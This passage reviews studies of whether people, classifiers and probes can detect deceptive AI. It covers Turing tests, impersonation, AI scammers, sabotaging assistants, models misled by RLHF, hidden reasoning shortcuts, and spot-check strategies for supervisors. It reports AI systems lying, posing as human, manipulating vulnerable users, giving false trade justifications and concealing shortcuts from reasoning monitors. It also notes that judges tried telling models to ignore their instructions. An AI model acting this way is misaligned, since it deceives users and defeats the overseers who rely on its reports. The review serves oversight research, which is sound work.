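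How skilful a deceiver looks also depends on who is trying to detect it, and AI judges can be gullible in their own ways. When Rahimirad and colleagues ran Good players on the largest Llama 3.1 model, they won less often than those on a medium-sized version because they tended to agree when an Evil player asked to join the party. Deceivers that looked skilful against such players would look inept against the sharper crewmates in Mirakhor's games. AI-only games show how well a model's lies work on particular models, but nobody has established that people fall for the same lies.

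None of the three human experiments provides the figures needed to calculate a d′ for people detecting an AI deceiver in a group. LLMafia measured whether people could tell which player was the machine, MaKTO's games mostly measured who won, and GRAIL's measured how well a machine reads people.

The models that faced people in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026. LLMafia used a model with 8 billion parameters, MaKTO started from Qwen2.5-72B, and the others included GPT-4o and o4-mini. Newer models can probably avoid many of the slips that exposed these models, such as accidental confessions and messages of the wrong length. It is less clear whether they are better at making people believe something false, since even the much newer models in Mirakhor's games were bad at deceiving other machines.

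## From 2025: telling a machine from a person, and a lying machine from an honest one

Experiments outside hidden-role games, some with newer models, have tested separately whether people can spot a machine and whether they can spot a liar.

### Picking out the person

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test 1,023 times with 284 students and paid online workers. Judges saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. Some AI systems received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s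 that follows simple rules.

| AI system | Judges took it for the person | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, short prompt | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 36% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 21% | 1.1 |

The d′ values come from the formula for pairs, and a positive value means judges tended to pick the real person. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time, so they noticed a difference but usually mistook the machine for the person.

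Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked whether the other party was human in 19%, but they did best when they said something bizarre to see what would happen or tried to override the model's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. Knowing more about language models or frequently using chatbots made no consistent difference. Students did better than online workers against all six opponents, perhaps because they attended the same university as the people they were trying to recognise.

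Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because less Finnish text is available for training and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. They used ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own prompt from a description of the experiment. They also told it to match the length of each answer the human gave, which removed a difference that might have given it away. Thirty-six people questioned the model and another participant for as long as they liked. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

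Segersven and Henttonen said in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Such a test is easy to pass in a small study because, with only 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

The judges' reasons are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 judgements, each made after a single question, by what the judge had relied on. Wrong answers were 35 percentage points more common than right ones when judges relied on wording, but right answers were 14 points more common when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. Half of the participants relied on wording first, and many took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. The categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the judgements.

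People judging human liars mostly use cues that point in the right direction. These judges used slang as a cue, which misled them because a model can produce slang on request. This supports the prediction that people will look for the wrong signs in machines, although the judges had to recognise machines rather than lies.

### An impostor among friends

People might do better with someone they know well. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a judge chat with a friend and with an impostor pretending to be that friend. When all three were humans who knew each other, judges picked the friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%).

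The researchers then built an AI to impersonate a member of their own team. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by 2026, and drew on an archive of 434,085 messages that he had sent or received over about ten years. Before each reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages most relevant to the chat and added them to a prompt that already contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

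Twenty of his friends took part, having known him for more than six years on average. In ten rounds the AI and another friend both pretended to be him, and the judge chose the AI seven times. In 20 rounds the AI competed with the man himself, and his friends chose correctly 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 43% to 82%. He was answering two chats at once, which may have made him harder to recognise.

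The AI tended to overdo the man's style. It repeated the same emojis and used one of his favourite phrases too early. When one friend called it incompetent, it did not respond, and the friend thought the real man would have pushed back. Another friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI in that round saw the same exchange but did not follow up on it.

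Nobody had told the friends that an AI might be playing. When the researchers asked them directly afterwards, only six of the 20 said they had suspected one. All of them knew that one player was an impostor, but most seem to have been on guard only against a human one. The researchers did not ask the same question after games without an AI, so it is unclear how many of the six had noticed real signs of an AI.

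### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

In ordinary online discussion, most people are not looking for an impostor. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts made their arguments more persuasive by falsely claiming a personal history, such as being a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had raised a concern that AI was writing the accounts' comments.

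The silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum discourages users from publicly accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, and the researchers did not ask anyone what they had suspected. Still, the accounts were active for months among users practised at finding faults in arguments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and none of the users had agreed to take part. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university issued a warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

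The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. That method can measure how persuasive a model's arguments are, but not whether people become suspicious on their own. Asking the forum's users for consent beforehand would have alerted them. In many laboratory studies, researchers compromise by having participants agree to some deception without telling them what it will be, but this probably makes participants somewhat more wary than they would be in daily life.

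### What people do once they know

Recognising a machine exposes a lie if the machine claims to be human, but reveals little about whether its other statements are true. If one of 20 AI agents in a workplace were deceptive, a person who recognised all 20 as machines would still not know which one it was.

An experiment on advice shows how little protection this knowledge can give. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, without telling them which. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 said their adviser was an AI, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person. Many people were therefore inclined to answer "AI" in either case. The two figures give a d′ of about 1.5. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's,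 which probably helped participants identify it.

In the last of five conversations, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer and was right half the time. GPT-5 persuaded participants in 78% of cases when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded them in 65% of cases when right and 33% when wrong. If accepting an answer counts as judging it true, d′ is about 0.4 for GPT-5's claims and 0.8 for people's, although the difference could be due to chance. Nearly everyone advised by GPT-5 knew it was a machine, and most of them still accepted its false answers.

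Being told that someone is a machine can change how people treat them in other ways. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were people, and they did not know how they were labelled on the others' screens.

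In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than the others, £0.73 a round compared with £0.88. The other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

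Nobody in this game had a hidden role or private information to lie about, so the lower offers don't necessarily mean people thought the "AI" players were dishonest. They may have expected a machine to accept less, or felt that it deserved less. The label cost players money regardless of what they did. It would penalise honest agents along with deceptive ones in a mixed group, much as Diplomacy players suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer of its promises.

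In the study by Jones and colleagues, believing that an adviser was a machine had no such effect. Among people with human advisers, those who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded about as often as the rest. Perhaps people treat a machine worse when they are competing with it for money than when it offers to help.

### RogueAI: which of two machines is lying?

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, told players that both suspects were machines, so players did not have to tell a machine from a person. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective who had to find out, for example, which of two chatbots had sent an insulting email from the festival's account. They knew that exactly one chatbot might lie. They could ask each one up to four questions, in any order, and then chose which one to "shut off".

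Both agents ran on GPT-4.1 and were told that each would survive only if it convinced the detective to shut off the other. One always had to tell the truth. The other was the culprit and could lie, or tell the truth whenever that seemed safer. Neither agent saw the other's conversation with the player.

Players finished 415 of the 467 games they started, and they chose the liar in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Guessing would score 50%, and the formula for pairs gives

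d′ = √2 × z(0.566) = 1.414 × 0.166 = 0.23

This is almost the same as the 0.20 to 0.24 for people judging human liars. It also fits the prediction that people who have only an AI's words to judge by will score a few points above chance. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true d′ could be between about 0.1 and 0.4. Visitors could also play more than once, which makes the estimate a little less certain.

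More questions did not help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Most players put much the same questions to both agents, but those who did so were not reliably more accurate. Two other approaches went with lower accuracy:

| What the player did | Share of games | Correct if they did | Correct if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused an agent directly | 37% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
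| Asked about a specific fact in the case | 43% | 52.8% | 59.5% |

Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. But the 10-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Players who were already confused may also have been quicker to accuse, in which case the accusations did no harm.

The players could ask for facts but had no evidence to check the answers against. In the email case, the honest chatbot's alibi was that it had been busy with routine checks, and the detective had no log to compare this with. The failure of factual questions therefore shows little about whether evidence helps people catch liars. The experiment tested questioning without evidence, which doesn't help much with human liars either.

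### A signature that players did not use

The lying agent did sound different from the honest one. Its answers were slightly shorter, at 71 words compared with 75. It hedged with words such as "perhaps" or "probably" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the honest agent, and it asked the player questions three times as often.

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to pick the liar from the two agents in each game, using these features and the number of ellipses. It was right 75.6% of the time in games it had not trained on, with a d′ of about 1.0, four times the players'. Even the rule "shut off whichever agent has used fewer words" was right 60.8% of the time. For judging one agent at a time, a d′ of 1.0 would give about 69% correct, close to the 68% that Hartwig and Bond calculated for equations that combine several cues to human lying.

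The classifier had a large advantage because it learned from hundreds of games in which the researchers had marked the liar. Most players played one game and heard five or six answers in total. At the rates Candussio and colleagues measured, the liar would ask about one question back in a game of that length, and the honest agent would ask about one in every three games. A player could easily notice that question without knowing that liars asked them more often.

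Candussio and colleagues write that the players' accuracy is consistent with their ignoring the most revealing signs entirely. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure which signs the players reacted to. Players might have noticed the hedging but given more weight to something useless, such as a friendly tone. Comparing the players' verdicts with the agents' wording, as Hartwig and Bond did for human speakers, would help settle this, and the game's records should contain the necessary data.

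Much of the signature may also come from the agents' instructions. The lying agent was told to divert certain questions without answering them directly, which would produce evasions, and the honest one was told to explain anything it left out, which would produce longer answers. A deceptive agent with different instructions, or one that deceives unprompted, might not hedge or ask questions back.

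The players were festival visitors with nothing at stake, they played in Italian, and every agent used the same model. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 60% across only three cases, although that spread could be chance. Accuracy was lowest in the case where the liar also had to impersonate a superhero. Despite these limits, RogueAI directly measured how well people tell a deceptive AI from an honest one, which the hidden-role experiments did not.

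### Advice that is always wrong

RogueAI's players knew that one agent might lie. In their other three experiments, Jones and colleagues told participants only that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. In the first two, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which they told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to make things up.

Each participant answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with the adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant.

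| Fifth question | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, had feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right, had feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to discount the bad adviser. Without it, they followed an adviser that had misled them four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. People in the last two rows had been 95% confident on average, so they were probably less likely than unsure people to change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

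These experiments support the prediction that people with no particular reason to be suspicious accept most of an AI's false claims. Trust was high from the first conversation. Still, in the early conversations, which covered questions people felt sure about, they accepted true answers more often than false ones, even without feedback, but they did not carry that doubt over to the next question.

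Feedback would benefit an agent that tells the truth until a lie is useful, a weakness that matters more for deceptive agents than for merely bad ones. Of the advisers, the one with a perfect record was the most dangerous when it finally argued for something false. In the first experiment, it persuaded over 96% of the people to whom it gave a false answer at the end. In the third, it talked 67% out of a correct answer they had been sure of.

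Participants who received feedback also had trouble working out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7, those with the bad adviser gave an average rating of 5.7 to the likelihood that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them. They had learned that its answers were false but not that it was deceiving them. The difference doesn't matter for choosing an answer, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to correct an agent or shut it down.

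Conversation made the adviser more persuasive. In the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 42% of the people who talked with it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. As with human liars, talking to the source did not protect people.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues have added a fourth persuasion experiment with newer models, bringing the total to 3,996 people. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

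In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. In the fourth experiment, the results depended on the model:

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
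|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theory or argued against it. Among the other three models, telling fewer falsehoods did not make a model less persuasive. Most of what GPT-4o said for the theories was accurate. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

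Participants' ratings of the model give some indication of whether they felt misled. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger and the model as no more biased than those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more. Across all four experiments, the model got slightly better ratings when it argued against the theory, and that advantage did not reliably depend on how much of the conversation was false. Neither result suggests that people noticed the falsehoods.

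After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. This is the strongest form of feedback, because it came immediately and from a source that participants had reason to believe. In daily life, somebody would first have to discover the deception.

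People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by only about 9 percentage points, and that increase could be due to chance. Across the four models, conversations arguing against the theories cut that share by 24 points. A deceived group member may therefore pass on less than they have come to believe. But these were mock posts about conspiracy theories, which people may be embarrassed to share. A colleague's false report about software would carry no such stigma.

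### A week of texting

Most of these conversations lasted minutes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a slower deception, romance-baiting fraud, in which scammers befriend someone by text for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. The researchers told 22 people that they would be texting two other people for a week. One was a human operator, and the other was an AI agent imitating the way people text. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, identifies the AI as a Claude agent.

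Participants trusted the AI agent more than the human operator (p = 0.007). Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that 46% downloaded an app when the agent asked, compared with 18% when the person asked. Participants also sent the agent about 80% of their messages.

With 22 people, the two percentages amount to roughly ten people and four, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study can't provide a d′ either, because it had no honest partner to compare with the two deceptive ones. Participants may also have thought an app was safe because researchers had introduced them to the person recommending it. The 80% suggests that participants may have trusted the AI more simply because it put more effort into the conversation, or at least drew more out of them.

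Automatic filters did no better than people. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used tools for detecting harmful content, and the tools flagged none of them. The messages are mostly friendly and supportive until the scammer mentions money, so these filters have nothing to flag.

In this kind of fraud, recognising the machine would be enough to expose the deception, because the friendship depends on the victim believing that the friend is a person. But asking directly is no use, because the commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested readily posed as human and denied being AI, even when the researchers prompted them to disclose it.

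## 2024 to 2026: people supervising agents that may deceive them

People who supervise AI agents at work have advantages that Werewolf players and laboratory judges lack. They usually have files and logs, and they can ask for work to be redone or repeat part of it themselves. But they see few lies among many honest reports, the agent may know more about the task than they do, and they are seldom told to expect deception. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the danger, describing frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

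### Documents, but no time to read them

In their 2024 review, Jones and Bergen describe a test by Benton and colleagues that put people in roughly this position. Participants had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision based on 40,000 words of documents, and earned a $30 bonus if they got it right. Some had help from an honest AI assistant, and others from one instructed to sabotage them subtly, moderately or aggressively. Of those with the aggressive saboteur, 56% made the wrong decision, compared with 19% of those with the honest assistant.

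The participants could check the assistant's claims against the documents, but at 250 words a minute, reading everything would have taken more than two and a half hours. The test measured what participants decided, not whether they detected the deception, so some of the 56% may have distrusted the assistant and still chosen wrongly. Some participants cross-examined the assistant, judging by their stated reasons for suspecting it.

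Questioning an agent is less reliable than checking its records. Jones and Bergen also describe a stock-trading simulation by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 usually acted on an insider tip although it had been told that management disapproved. When asked about the trade, it gave a different justification more than 80% of the time. Its answers would usually have misled a supervisor, who could have found the tip by reading its incoming messages.

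### When training rewards approval

A model can also mislead people without being told to. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model may learn to produce more of them.

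*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the outputs of two small models, one for reading questions and one for programming, before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

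| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The readers used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless.

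After training, the reading model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while those it wrote before training typically failed the first. Training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests like those the students wrote.

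As in Benton and colleagues' experiment, people had the evidence but little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had an easier job than most supervisors in one respect, because they only had to look for wrong answers and they saw many of them.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented the result as a side effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading experiment and found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The likely reason, which they found in the code, is that the training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward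 model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

In the original experiment, accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model as well as on the missing text.

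In a reply published with the critique on LessWrong, the original researchers said shortening texts is common when computing power is limited. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but it doesn't explain why a model should learn to answer questions about text it hasn't seen.

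Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they reran only one of the three training set-ups. The finding that people accepted most of this model's wrong answers still stands, but it is much less clear that normal training would produce such a model. The programming result is probably more reliable. The training program also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of that effect.

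The missing text also makes it doubtful that the reading model was lying. A model that couldn't know the right answer during training was guessing and then making up support for its guess. An evaluator needs to reject the answer either way, but someone looking for deceptive agents would want to distinguish lying from guessing.

Other evidence supports the general worry about training on approval. Jones and Bergen describe experiments by Williams and colleagues, who trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful reassurance. The models learned to recognise those users, even when they made up only 2% of users. In a therapy task, a model behaved manipulatively with 95% of the vulnerable users and 2% of the others, so a supervisor who tested it by talking to it as a sensible person would have seen almost nothing wrong.

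### Patterns across many reports

Some deception may be nearly invisible in any single answer but obvious across a hundred, like a habit of always answering with the same letter. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, simulated long projects in which one AI agent did 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up and another supervised it. Random events put the first agent under pressure. For example, it might learn that all its research results had been lost, which gave it an incentive to invent some. After the project, a third AI, the auditor, reviewed the complete history for deception.

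The auditor found that deception increased with pressure in the 11 models tested. Some deceptions formed chains, in which later statements built on or covered up earlier ones, and these were visible only in the whole history. The supervisor's trust fell as deception continued, even when the work still looked good.

No people took part, and the auditor was a model whose verdicts on another model could be wrong, so the study can't show how often a human supervisor would notice deception. But it suggests that supervisors should sometimes reread an agent's old reports together instead of judging each new one as it arrives. Werewolf players also catch liars by looking back at whether their votes fit their story.

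### A second AI that argues back

A supervisor who knows less than the agent could ask another AI to challenge it. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, which Jones and Bergen summarise, people answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time on their own and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two language models that had read the story and argued for different answers.

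More capable debaters made the judges more accurate. But when a single AI adviser argued for a false answer, more capable advisers misled people more often. As models improve, people may therefore become easier to deceive if they rely on one adviser, but harder to deceive if they hear both sides.

The 88% is far above the 56.6% that visitors scored in RogueAI, although those visitors could also question one honest and one lying machine. The tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that the debaters had read the same story and could answer each other, while RogueAI's chatbots had no shared record and never saw each other's statements. Letting the judges join the debate made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that talking to a speaker doesn't by itself help people detect lies.

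Debate also requires one side to argue for the truth, which Khan and colleagues guaranteed by assigning the sides. In a workplace, two copies of the same model might make the same mistake or both have a reason to hide it.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor may be able to read it. People judging human liars have never had such access. A supervisor who read the Werewolf agent's private reasoning, for example, would have seen at once that its innocent-looking message was deceptive.

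How much people can learn from reading a model's reasoning depends on how developers train the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

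A person who looked for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three after it. They would also have seen far fewer shortcuts after the penalty and concluded that the model had improved more than it had. Google could count the shortcuts that the reasoning left out only because it had another way to identify them. It cites this as an example of why it does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

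This was a single training run, and a shortcut isn't always a deception. But the accident gives supervisors a reason to ask how a model was trained before they rely on its reasoning. A stated plan to mislead someone is strong evidence of deception, but its absence is weaker evidence of honesty, especially if training has punished the model for admitting things. Supervisors who read the reasoning also have more text to get through, and lack of time was already the main problem in the experiments with documents.

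### People who use lie detectors

A lie-detecting program could save time if people used it well. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment with a fictitious lie detector, people read statements that others had written about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Half of the statements were lies. The detector's verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other. The table shows how often the detector, and the people using it, rated a random truth as more truthful than a random lie. The d′ values assume normal curves of equal width.

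| Detector | Detector alone | People using it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% (d′ 1.8) | 76% (d′ 1.0) |
| Weak | 54% (d′ 0.1) | 57% (d′ 0.2) |

People with the accurate detector did worse than the detector alone, but much better than people with the weak detector, whose d′ was about the same as that of unaided judges in earlier research. People with the accurate detector seem to have gained about half the improvement it could have given them.

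They lost much of the rest because they resisted accusations, and they resisted more when the detector was more confident. People who thought they were better than the detector also followed it less. Even in the group with the accurate detector, the average participant rated their own performance slightly above the detector's.

Loconte and colleagues review earlier experiments, which produced mixed results. In one by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a lie-detection program was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments. In another, by von Schenk and colleagues, people who chose to consult a detector followed its accusations more readily than people who were shown its verdicts without asking. A supervisor who seeks out a detector may therefore trust it too much rather than too little.

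Rejecting accusations can be sensible at work, where lies are rarer than in this experiment. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 reports are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 89% of the lies and 89% of the honest reports, it will flag about 18 lies and 108 honest reports, so only about one accusation in seven will be correct.

### Do detectors work on AI lies?

Some detectors for AI lies are probes, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activity, as Luikham's did. One probe was 99.3% successful at ranking the outputs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own models and found it little better than guessing. This may be because their models hadn't learned to deceive in the same way, or because a probe has nothing to detect when a model has no internal representation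 of the right answer.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested earlier probes more broadly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They had three language models answer questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A good probe should rate the assistant's true answer as more honest than the character's false one.

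A probe could score well on this test by recognising the instruction to play a character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true answers after the same instruction as the false ones. In another test, only the false answer followed the instructions. For instance, the model was told to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the two answers were 13 in round brackets and 11 in square brackets. The table shows how often four of the probes ranked a random true answer above a random false one in Llama 3.3 70B (chance is 50%).

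| Probe | Instructions differ | Same instructions | False answer follows orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by asking the model "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| Trained on a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| Built from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 55% | 33% | 5% |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The third probe uses the method that had scored 99.3% on the deliberately trained model. Its score of 3% means that it nearly always takes the false answer for the true one. Many of the earlier probes had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually goes together with honesty. This weakness would matter most for an agent told to deceive people, because such an agent is obeying when it lies.

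The new probe passed every test, partly because its training data included false answers that followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other such confusions remain. On another model, Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of their special tests but failed when the true and false answers came after the same instructions. A character who says the Earth is flat does not deceive anyone who knows about the role-play, so the tests show whether a probe can recognise falsehoods that the model can identify as false, not whether it can catch an agent that is hiding something.

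Supervisors tend to misuse an accurate detector, and a detector that was accurate elsewhere may be wrong about their agent. They could deal with the second problem by testing the detector on any of the agent's past reports that someone has already checked.

### Checking reports at random

Supervisors can also check some reports against evidence without first forming an opinion of the agent's honesty. Suppose a supervisor checks 5% of an agent's reports, chosen at random, and a check exposes a lie 90% of the time. Each lie then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, of being exposed. If the agent lies in 20 reports, the probability of exposing at least one lie is

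1 − (1 − 0.045)^20 = 1 − 0.955^20 ≈ 0.60

This is a 60% chance of catching the agent, without any skill at reading its manner or wording. The calculation assumes that:

- each lie is in a separate report, and all reports are equally likely to be checked;
- the agent can't predict which reports the supervisor will check, and keeps lying at the same rate;
- every lie is equally easy to expose, and missing one doesn't make it more likely that the supervisor will miss the next;
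- the evidence comes from a source that the agent doesn't control.

The 90% is the most optimistic of these figures. In Wen and colleagues' first set-up, readers rejected only about 35% of the model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF. At that rate, the chance of exposing at least one of 20 lies falls to 30%. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may miss this kind of error because the checkers can be misled too. Giving each check enough time could therefore help more than doing many quick ones.

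Random checks work best against an agent that lies often. Each lie has only a 4.5% chance of being caught, so the agent would have to lie 66 times for the supervisor to have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. The supervisor should check every report that could do serious harm if false, such as a claim that a safety test has passed.

Checks also turn up honest mistakes. If the agent writes 1,000 reports, 20 of which are lies, a supervisor who checks 50 will expose about one lie. If 5% of the honest reports contain mistakes, the same checks will also find about two of those, and the supervisor will still have to work out which errors are lies and which are mistakes.

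Supervisors can improve their chances of catching lies by using suspicion to decide which reports to check. The table compares ways of choosing 50 of the 1,000 reports when 20 of the 1,000 are lies and the other assumptions are unchanged.

| How the supervisor chooses 50 reports | Chance of exposing each lie | Chance of exposing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5% | 60% |
| From those an average human judge would call lies | 5.4% | 67% |
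| From those an 89% accurate detector flags | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| From those a detector flags when it is wrong 89% of the time | 0.6% | 11% |

Human suspicion adds little, because the average judge mistakes 39% of honest statements for lies. The accurate detector helps a lot, even though six out of seven of its accusations are false, because checking an honest report does little harm compared with punishing an honest agent. But a detector that rates honest statements as more suspicious than lies, as several probes did in the stress tests, would direct the supervisor away from the lies.

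A supervisor who doesn't know whether their detector works or is backwards could check 25 reports chosen at random and 25 that it flags. The chance of exposing at least one lie would be about 98% if the detector works and 40% if it is backwards. Over time, the supervisor could also use the random half to see whether the detector's flags match what the checks find.
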